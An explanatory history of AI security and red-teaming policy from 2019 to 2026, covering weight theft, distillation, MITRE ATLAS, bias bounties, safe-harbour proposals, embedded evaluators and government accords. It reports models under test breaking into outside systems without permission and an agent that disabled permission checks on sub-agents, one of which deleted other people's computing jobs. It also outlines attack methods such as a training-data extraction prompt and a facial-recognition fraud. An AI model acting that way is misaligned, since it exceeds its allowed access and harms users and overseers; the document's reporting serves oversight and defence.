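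Anthropic also had an intrusion that spring. A few contractors at companies that label its training data exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, though nobody took any weights. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and ended the access within 90 minutes.

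People have also copied models without stealing the weights. In *distillation*, a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this on an industrial scale to models from several American companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic tries to prevent distillation by having a smaller model shorten and reword some of what its best model writes while working, so that a copier learns less. Anthropic admitted that this defence was "not yet highly robust", according to ai.rud.is. It also expected that closing such routes would make the weights themselves more attractive to thieves.

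These events fit the 2019 forecast that leading AI projects would become targets, but none is a known case of a state stealing weights. By early 2024, RAND had counted one or arguably two leaks of leading models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, and it did not blame a state for either. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

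One good example supports the claim that security gives laboratories time to work on safety. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release until it had built safeguards against misuse in hacking, and meanwhile let invited organisations use it to secure important software. It could not have done this if the model had already leaked. But if equally capable models such as GLM 5.3 were already free for anyone to use, as ai.rud.is suggested, the delay achieved little.

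Harjas draws a more drastic conclusion than Zabel and Muehlhauser from the same premises. If a state could easily steal an AI system that does research better than people, the laboratory that built it would lose the lead it meant to use for safety work. Harjas therefore thinks that American laboratories should not advance AI further until they can keep such a state out. By RAND's account, that would mean waiting for security level 5, which no company can reach alone. Rosen made the more modest proposal that the US government share classified threat assessments with the companies and lend them its expertise.

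### What "AI security" means in 2026

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected security staff to protect AI systems from people, but by 2026 the staff also had to protect computers from AI systems. In July and August of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models under test had attacked or entered outside systems without permission. The AI Safety Newsletter covered the first of these cases under the heading of models that "escape" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, in *AISN #78*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treated what the company had reported as a problem for both alignment and security specialists.

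An accident inside Anthropic gives a better idea of the daily work. An employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a group of very sensitive computers. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI, so the company noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but, as ai.rud.is points out, the company has no record to check this against. The causes, excessive permissions and missing logs, are familiar to security practitioners.

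In most other companies, "AI security" means something else. Maor (2026) wrote *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* for corporate security staff whose employers run models that anyone can download, and so have no secret weights to guard. These companies choose such models to save money and keep their data private, but many have not dealt with the risks. A draft guide to AI security policy by Educated Guesswork (2026) covers a wider range of topics, including deepfake fraud and chemical and biological weapons.

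Because the term is so broad, it is hard to say how many people now do the work that Open Philanthropy wanted done. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in jobs focused on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75. Sceptics had told Muehlhauser that there might be too few such jobs to justify the training.

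There seems to be no public count to check these figures against. RAND interviewed eight senior security staff from leading AI companies for its 2024 report, and most of them presumably had teams. If every job protecting a leading laboratory counts, demand has very probably passed 25 already, well before the forecast period ends in 2029. But Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind people who would work on defending against states because they were worried about catastrophe, and it isn't possible to tell from a company's payroll how many of its security engineers fit that description.

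## Reporting flaws in AI systems, from 2020

While the leading laboratories competed for security staff, few other organisations that used machine learning knew how to protect it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on their models. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems and wanted guidance.

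The Microsoft researchers had chosen organisations that should have done better than most. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. All had fairly mature machine-learning work, and none was a start-up. The gap was probably wider at other organisations. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), an interview study, cites a separate set of 72 interviews in which practitioners knew little about such threats because their employers prioritised working features.

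Only two of the 28 organisations had built their systems from scratch. The others used common toolkits or rented a service from a company such as Amazon or Google, so one flaw could affect many of them. For ordinary software, a public list called CVE has given each known vulnerability a number since 1999, and administrators can check whether they run the affected program. Machine learning had no such list, and hardly anyone paid outsiders to report its flaws or promised not to sue those who did.

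### Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft had formed a team in 2018 to attack its own AI systems. The team released some of its tools for free. Counterfit (2021) runs known attacks against a model automatically, and PyRIT (2024) helps testers send many hostile prompts to generative models.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the threat model the team starts from. It has five parts: the system, the person using it, the methods that person uses, the weakness that makes those methods work, and the resulting harm. The person doesn't have to be an attacker. In one case, the team tested how a chatbot answered a user in distress.

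In another case, an application that used AI to process videos contained an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, with a known vulnerability. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video to make the application's server send requests to other machines on its internal network. The AI model was working properly, so a tester who only typed prompts would have missed the problem, as practitioners at DEF CON had warned.

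The team also found that attackers seldom need the gradient methods that Carlini and Wagner used against image classifiers, because simpler tricks often work. This fits what Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018. The team's account is limited as evidence about safety, though, because Microsoft selected the cases and left the products unnamed. Readers learn a good deal about how to test a system, but not how often Microsoft's systems failed.

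### A shared list of attacks

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with eleven other organisations. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do inside ordinary computer networks, because security analysts already knew how to use that catalogue. MITRE later renamed the matrix ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems.

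ATLAS has a column for each *tactic*, an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. Each column lists the *techniques* that serve that goal. The entry for a technique has an identifying number, a description, and links to examples and to measures that may help against it. ATLAS also contains case studies that break an attack into steps and match each step to a technique.

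One of them concerns two people in China who got past the facial recognition on a local government's tax system, in a fraud that began in 2018:

1. They bought people's identity details and high-quality photographs of their faces on a black market.
2. They obtained cheap phones with modified software that could feed a video file to an app in place of the camera's picture.
3. They used another program to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces moved and blinked.
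4. When the tax system asked to see the user's face, the phone supplied a video, and the system accepted it.
5. They sent out false invoices through the system in the name of a shell company, and collected about $77 million.

A bank with a similar login can learn from the second step that it needs to check whether the picture comes from a real camera. Training its model to recognise faces more accurately would do little good, since the faces used were the right ones.

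Unlike CVE, ATLAS lists kinds of attack instead of individual flaws, so a company cannot use it to check whether a model it bought has a particular weakness. Many of its case studies are researchers' experiments. One describes how the two students at Brown University copied GPT-2, which caused no known harm. Defenders can learn from ATLAS which attacks are possible, but they still have to judge how likely those attacks are.

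### Paying for reports of bias

A bug bounty works best when the company and the finder agree on what counts as a bug. In 2021, Twitter tried one for algorithmic bias, a subject on which people often disagree.

In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's program for cropping image previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter's researchers tested it on pairs of faces and found a 4 per cent departure from equal treatment in favour of white people, and 8 per cent in favour of women. The company largely stopped using the program. It then published the code and, through the AI Village at DEF CON, offered up to $3,500 to anyone who could demonstrate other harms. Judges scored entries partly on the kind of harm and how many people it might affect.

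Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student in Switzerland, won. He generated artificial faces and altered them little by little to raise the program's scores. The faces tended to become slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Attackers probe classifiers in much the same way, but Kulynych used the method to find out whose faces the program scored lower. Another prizewinner showed that the program favoured Latin script over Arabic when cropping pictures containing text.

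Kulynych pointed out that much harmful technology does what its designers intended. A bounty for mistakes does not cover such harms, so someone who thinks a company should not rank faces at all cannot report that objection as a bug.

In *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, concluded that bounties could help uncover algorithmic harms, but that companies could not simply copy their security programmes. People whom an algorithm treats unfairly may not know that an algorithm was involved, and those who do may want compensation more than a repair. Ordinary bounty programmes attract technically skilled hackers, who may have little experience of the harm. The company that pays also decides which reports qualify, and often whether the finder may publish. The researchers wanted wider participation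 and legal protection for people who report harms, and warned against using bounties in place of a company's own checks.

The first bounties from the makers of language models were narrower than Twitter's. OpenAI began paying $200 to $20,000 for security flaws in April 2023, but excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what its models write, explaining that these were seldom separate bugs with a direct fix. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on many subjects. A universal jailbreak is closer to a software vulnerability, because the company can check whether the method works and whether a new filter stops it. Bias is harder to fit into a bounty program, because showing it takes statistics from many prompts, as at DEF CON in 2024.

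### Protection for people who test

Some of the most useful tests took place outside any bounty. In 2023 Carlini and others asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and began to print passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI in August and published in November, after the 90 days that software companies often get to fix a flaw before it is made public. Carlini had not waited like this in his early work on image classifiers.

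Other testers lost their accounts. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who was checking whether its program would reproduce frames from well-known films. Southen later co-wrote the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

The proposal sets out two voluntary promises for AI companies. Under the *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the *technical safe harbour*, it would not close their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, without the expense or publicity of a lawsuit.

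For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition was that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered some protection, but their terms left this decision to the company's "sole discretion," so a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company could not rely on it.

Developers have reasons to be careful. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent asks much the same questions as someone who wants to make one, and the company cannot tell them apart from the conversation. If it promises to leave researchers' accounts open, criminals will claim to be researchers. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are illegal to produce for any purpose. A published jailbreak may also work on other companies' models before anyone has a defence. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent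 bodies could decide which researchers to trust, or that companies could offer a proper appeal against a suspension. These proposals address the worry about impostors fairly well, but they may still leave out people like Southen, who had no university affiliation.

US law forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. Security research already had an exemption when some AI researchers and their supporters asked for another in 2024, to cover testing generative models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The office recognised that the research was valuable but found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of use and account bans, which an exemption would not change. It advised against one, and the government refused the request that October.

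That reasoning is hard to fault, and it strengthens the case for the technical safe harbour. It also left the companies to decide the matter, unless Congress chose to act.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group, including Carlini and Rumman Chowdhury, turned from protecting testers to handling the flaws they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems and rules of conduct for the people reporting them. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect those who sent them. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned. The centre would address a problem that did not arise with the CVE list. A jailbreak found in one company's model often works on its rivals' models and on products that other firms have built with them, and the finder can hardly contact all of these firms.

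How long a finder should wait before publishing a flaw depends on whether anyone can repair it. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce applies this principle in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which treats a problem as a *security vulnerability* only if people widely agree that it is bad, attackers could soon do real harm with it, and a specific technical fix is feasible. Transluce tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before making them public. Universal jailbreaks qualify, but most of what Transluce finds falls into a second class, *behavioural flaws*, such as a pattern of answers that makes a system unreliable or harms its users' wellbeing. The 2018 report on malicious uses had raised the question of what "patching" a trained model would mean. Transluce's position is that most flaws have no patch to wait for, which weakens the usual reason for keeping them secret.

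### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Safe harbours help people who test the products a company sells, but they do not give anyone access to unreleased models or show how the company monitors the models its own staff use. OpenAI wrote in an account of its external testing that it had let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But outsiders usually got the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late, because a model can do serious harm while a company is still using it internally. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

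Outside reviewers could also examine a company's documents. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising it. METR could criticise a company that gave it information, but it still depended on what the company chose to send.

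In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". The team's six members got company equipment, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

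OpenAI named its four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is studying whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. The agreements differ in what the assessors may publish.

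| Evaluator | What it may publish | What the company may remove or delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories, and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
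| Transluce at OpenAI | One report, over which it has editorial control | OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information; Transluce may publish no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Their findings, under OpenAI's general terms | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI's general terms on delaying publication also apply to Apollo and Transluce. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, which is reasonable if the delay has a limit.

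Redaction is different because the missing part may never be published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report from Anthropic, put the company's progress on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. METR's staff had begun the assessment in August, before the October announcement, on terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and printed a table of what it could and could not discuss.

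According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had further evidence for preferring a figure near two, and outsiders have to trust its judgement. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

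A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. Pip White, who heads the company's UK office, refused on 4 December to give the MPs an unredacted copy, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason has some merit, because if the evidence includes methods for speeding up AI research, publishing it could make the race between laboratories worse. But withholding the evidence also protects the company's profits, and the reason for doing so will still apply after somebody installs a fix. Letting the MPs read the evidence in private would have met part of the objection.

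METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

At OpenAI, most of the criticism has been about access. Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks there were not comparable to that. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal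 messages, and that talking with employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from its conversations with employees. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start one. But he thought that it fell short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

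Several of these agreements give evaluators the right to describe the restrictions placed on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential condition. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, using a standard form from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that sets minimum conditions for such work. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will hear disputes over redactions. This is better than leaving disputes to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own foundation.

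All of these evaluators work by invitation. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and either company could decline to invite a critic back. The safe-harbour proposal was meant to stop companies from deciding who may test their models. The 2026 agreements leave that decision with the companies, in exchange for letting evaluators examine the models much more closely. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or redact their reports. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, EconoTimes reported.

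## Security technologists in AI policy, from 2019

Government officials will need help from people who know how to attack AI systems if governments are to support outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to propose. Bruce Schneier spent much of 2019 asking the security profession to supply such people. His essay *Cybersecurity for the Public Interest* (2019) appeared in a professional journal at the start of that year. In March he gave a keynote and ran a day of panels at the RSA Conference, a large security trade show in San Francisco, and in August he repeated the appeal at Black Hat and DEF CON.

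### Schneier's call

A *public-interest technologist*, as Schneier uses the term, combines technical expertise with a concern for the public. One might advise a senator on encryption, write free privacy software, or look after a human-rights group's computers. Schneier told Dark Reading's *Black Hat Q&A* (2019) that a computer science degree was unnecessary, and that some public-interest technologists came from public policy or the social sciences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, he also counted adversarial research as public-interest work. On that view, Nicholas Carlini was doing public-interest work when he broke image classifiers, even if he did it because he liked puzzles.

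In his RSA keynote, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* (2019), Schneier said that "technology makes de facto policy that is more influential than any law". A company that encrypts every phone it sells, for example, has decided what the police can read before any legislature votes. Lawmakers who want a say therefore need to understand the technology, and its designers need to know what they are deciding for everyone else.

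Schneier thought technologists and politicians could hardly talk to each other. Technologists learn from failure, so they try the best solution they can think of and, if it fails, try another, but a politician who fails may never get a second chance. He wrote that this difference had led both sides to talk past each other during the Crypto Wars and had produced proposals that were technological disasters.

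AI was one of his examples. In his November 2019 essay *Technology and Policymakers*, he wrote that AI might make decisions more fairly and consistently than people do, but might also entrench bias, behave in ways nobody could explain, and give criminals and states a new target to hack. He had written that January that he would not want to make policy on AI and robotics "without a security technologist involved". His list of subjects that needed such people included algorithmic fairness as well as adversarial machine learning.

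Peter Shenkin, a reader of Schneier's blog, doubted that more technologists would settle the hard questions. He noted that qualified security experts argue on both sides of the encryption debate, and that some support government access because encryption protects people who share images of child abuse. He also feared that the technologists most interested in policy would be those with the most extreme politics. Shenkin is right that expertise cannot decide how much privacy to give up for better policing, and Schneier's essay does not settle that question either. But an expert can show that a proposal will not work, as Matt Blaze did with the Clipper chip, and legislators of any political view need that information.

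*Videos and Links from the Public-Interest Technology Track at the RSA Conference* lists speakers including Peter Eckersley, a co-author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and Travis Moore, who had founded a programme that places technologists in Congress. Anil John, a civil servant who attended some of the sessions, commented that the panellists sometimes seemed to be talking *at* government, and asked Schneier to invite more people who had made their careers in government.

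### Whether the career exists

Schneier gave three reasons for the shortage. Few technologists had the skills or the wish to work on policy, so he wanted universities to teach it and companies to grant sabbaticals for it. He considered the lack of demand more urgent, because legislatures, agencies, charities and newspapers had few such jobs and often did not realise they needed any. Technologists who wanted this work and employers who offered it also had trouble finding each other without job boards and conferences.

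Schneier took public-interest law as his model. In his account, the field did not exist in the 1960s until organisations such as the Ford Foundation created it by paying for legal-aid clinics at universities and fellowships at civil-rights groups. By 2019 a fifth of Harvard's law graduates went into such work. The American Civil Liberties Union could advertise a post at between a third and a tenth of the normal salary and get hundreds of applicants. Schneier said that basically no computer science graduates did the equivalent. At Black Hat he said this was "because the path probably doesn't exist", according to Symantec's *BlackHat 2019* (2019).

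The history is slightly oversimplified, since civil-rights lawyers were winning important cases well before the 1960s. The comparison also has a weakness, because a lawyer who brings a proper case can make a judge rule on it, while even a well-funded technologist can only give advice that officials are free to ignore.

By 2026 technologists had a route into policy work, though a narrow one. TechCongress, the nonprofit Moore founded, pays technologists to spend a year working for members or committees of Congress. It had placed 140 in eleven years, according to QOSHE's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One was Victoria Houed, who hoped to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes fellows who went on to staff jobs. The 2026 group had 15 members, whose subjects included AI, cybersecurity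 and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. That is about one fellow for every 36 members of Congress. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, Aleena Khan, who helps run the programme, still called technology policy "a hard space to break into" for people without experience or connections.

The path has become harder to follow in the rest of the federal government. Schneier had wanted to expand the US Digital Service, which President Obama set up to bring technologists into government. President Trump turned it into the US DOGE Service in January 2025, as part of a drive to cut the federal workforce. Nearly 325,000 federal employees left over the following year, according to We the Builders' *One year in*, a statement by three groups of civic technologists. The groups are hardly neutral, because they speak for people who lost their jobs. Most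 of the employees who left were not technologists, but the groups report that experienced technical staff also left in large numbers, so newcomers have fewer people to learn from. They also warn recruits that officials may use their projects for surveillance, and advise them to consider state governments, charities and contractors instead.

In AI, Schneier's demand problem has eased. METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes that test models employ people to do the work he described, and none of them existed in 2019. But funding for advocacy is less secure. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress on catastrophic risks from 2023, stopped most of its work in 2025 because it ran out of money.

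### Red-teaming becomes a legal term

Security practice entered AI policy mainly through a borrowed method, red-teaming. The White House had backed the DEF CON contest in August 2023, and on 30 October President Biden signed an order that defined *AI red-teaming* for federal agencies. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines it as "a structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's flaws and weak points, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The testing is usually done by a dedicated team, which uses adversarial methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations of the system, or ways to misuse it.

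Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compared the order's definition of red-teaming with the narrower meaning in security. The order didn't require testers to imagine an attacker or carry out an attack, so nearly any organised search for faults could count, including a bug bounty or an automated scan. Geiger and Chopra thought agencies should distinguish between these methods because each finds different things, and warned against relying on red-teaming at the expense of other safeguards. A company that finds a flaw still needs a way to repair it and a plan for when somebody exploits it.

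They welcomed the inclusion of bias and other harmful outputs, which people had tested for at DEF CON, where Geiger was a judge. Their main complaint was about who would do the testing. The order covered developers and agencies at length but did not mention independent researchers, and it was unclear whether the legal protections for security research covered somebody who tested a model for discrimination. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group to which Geiger belonged, advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had to write the guidelines. *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* (Mitchell, 2024) reported that the council mainly emphasized the difference between security testing and other testing.

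The order's compulsory part was much narrower than its definition. Developers had to report their red-team results to the government only for a "dual-use foundation model", a large general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. Its examples of such risks were helping amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. A firm selling a small, biased program for screening job applicants would not have had to report any results under this rule. But other parts of the order called for action on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, and for giving workers and their unions a say in how employers use AI.

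President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still uses the first sentence of the definition but omits the examples, including discriminatory outputs. The omission was probably editorial rather than political, since the glossary takes the wording from a guide to secure software that NIST published in July 2024, while Biden was president.

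The definition did little to establish what makes a good test. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants from universities, government and companies agreed that there were still no best practices for AI red-teaming (CSET, 2025). When a company says it will "red-team this model for safety", people tend to take this as a promise that the model will be safe, but no red team can guarantee that.

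CSET suggested testing a model with and without its safeguards to see how much difference they make. Testers could also count how many characters of a prompt they have to change to get it past the safeguards. If the number rises from 5 to 50 after an update, the developers have some evidence of progress, though an attacker with a different method may need no more effort than before.

### Adversarial testing in European law

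The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers it runs on from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The text of the Act also reflects the research on spam filters and image classifiers. For "high-risk" systems, which include programs for screening job applicants, it names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that designers must guard against where appropriate. Ten years earlier, few people outside a small research field would have recognised these terms.

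Security teams normally test for what an attacker could do, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of large models to look for "systemic risks", which it defines broadly enough to include serious effects on fundamental rights and on society. In practice the scope is somewhat narrower. The voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers use to show compliance, names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

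The Act also leaves out some of what makes security testing credible. It allows developers to do the adversarial testing themselves and gives no safe harbour to outsiders who test a model uninvited.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team at the institute would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

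The institute was already using red teams and threat models, so the new name described much of what its staff did. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle said the work would not change. The institute still studies dangers that don't involve criminals, such as models that evade their developers' control. The change did most to sideline bias and unfair treatment, which had never been central to the institute's work and now had no obvious place in it.

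The American institute was part of NIST and had begun organising work on red-teaming guidelines. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) described how committees of outside experts would help, and restated Biden's definition as though it required adversarial methods. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought in the institute's partners. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

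The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security", but Lutnick kept the security work. The center tests for "demonstrable" risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems. It also has an unfamiliar duty to industry. It is the companies' main point of contact in government and is supposed to resist foreign rules that would burden American firms. Promoting the products it tests gives the center a conflict of interest, even if the tests are sound.

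### The White House accord

In 2026 the US government moved back towards testing AI models before release. In May it announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in advance, under Biden-era arrangements that Trump's officials had renegotiated (CGTN, 2026). An executive order on AI innovation and security followed on 1 June.

The next day OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework. It included "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the plan in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan observed that federal policymakers were still looking for an approach when one of the companies they might regulate offered a complete one. Schneier had wanted security people to help write policy,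 but in this case they were commenting on a plan that a company had written.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the government adopted another voluntary framework in August after meeting the leading companies, and kept the text private. This fits poorly with security practice and with *Keys Under Doormats*, which called for officials to publish their requirements so that outsiders could check them.

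The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, was public from 29 September 2026, the day President Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers. The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

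| Layer | What each company should have | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems found | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | An independent outsider who assesses the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
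| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from all the others | First review meeting by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

Companies already check their accounts and computer security in much this way, with one group running the controls and another inspecting them. Under the accord, the companies are to use this method to guard against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and the newer danger of their models breaking into other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this newer danger with recent admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside the test.

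The four layers are less independent than they look, because the internal team, the auditor and the directors will all rely heavily on records that the controls produce. For example, Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the AI agent that deleted other people's computing jobs, so an auditor who read only the logs would have found nothing wrong.

Security practice would also require more than the commitments with deadlines contain. Stan points out that companies must hire auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments include no duty to publish the auditors' findings and no protection for testers whom the company did not hire. They are also voluntary, and the text allows for future laws but does not promise any. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

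The signatories and the White House interpreted it differently. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Seven years after Schneier said he would not want AI policy made without a security technologist, the most prominent government officials at the December meeting had not made careers in computer security. Stan names five: Jay Clayton, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Michael Kratsios. Their backgrounds are in law, business, investment and technology policy, though they may well have had security specialists to advise them.

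### Has security narrowed AI policy?

Critics of these changes think governments have *securitised* AI policy, meaning they now treat AI mainly as a matter of national defence and crime. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, said he was deeply concerned that the British government had cut bias from the remit of its renamed institute. Biased software can refuse somebody a job or a benefit without any criminal or foreign state being involved, so an institute that looks for attackers may never examine it.

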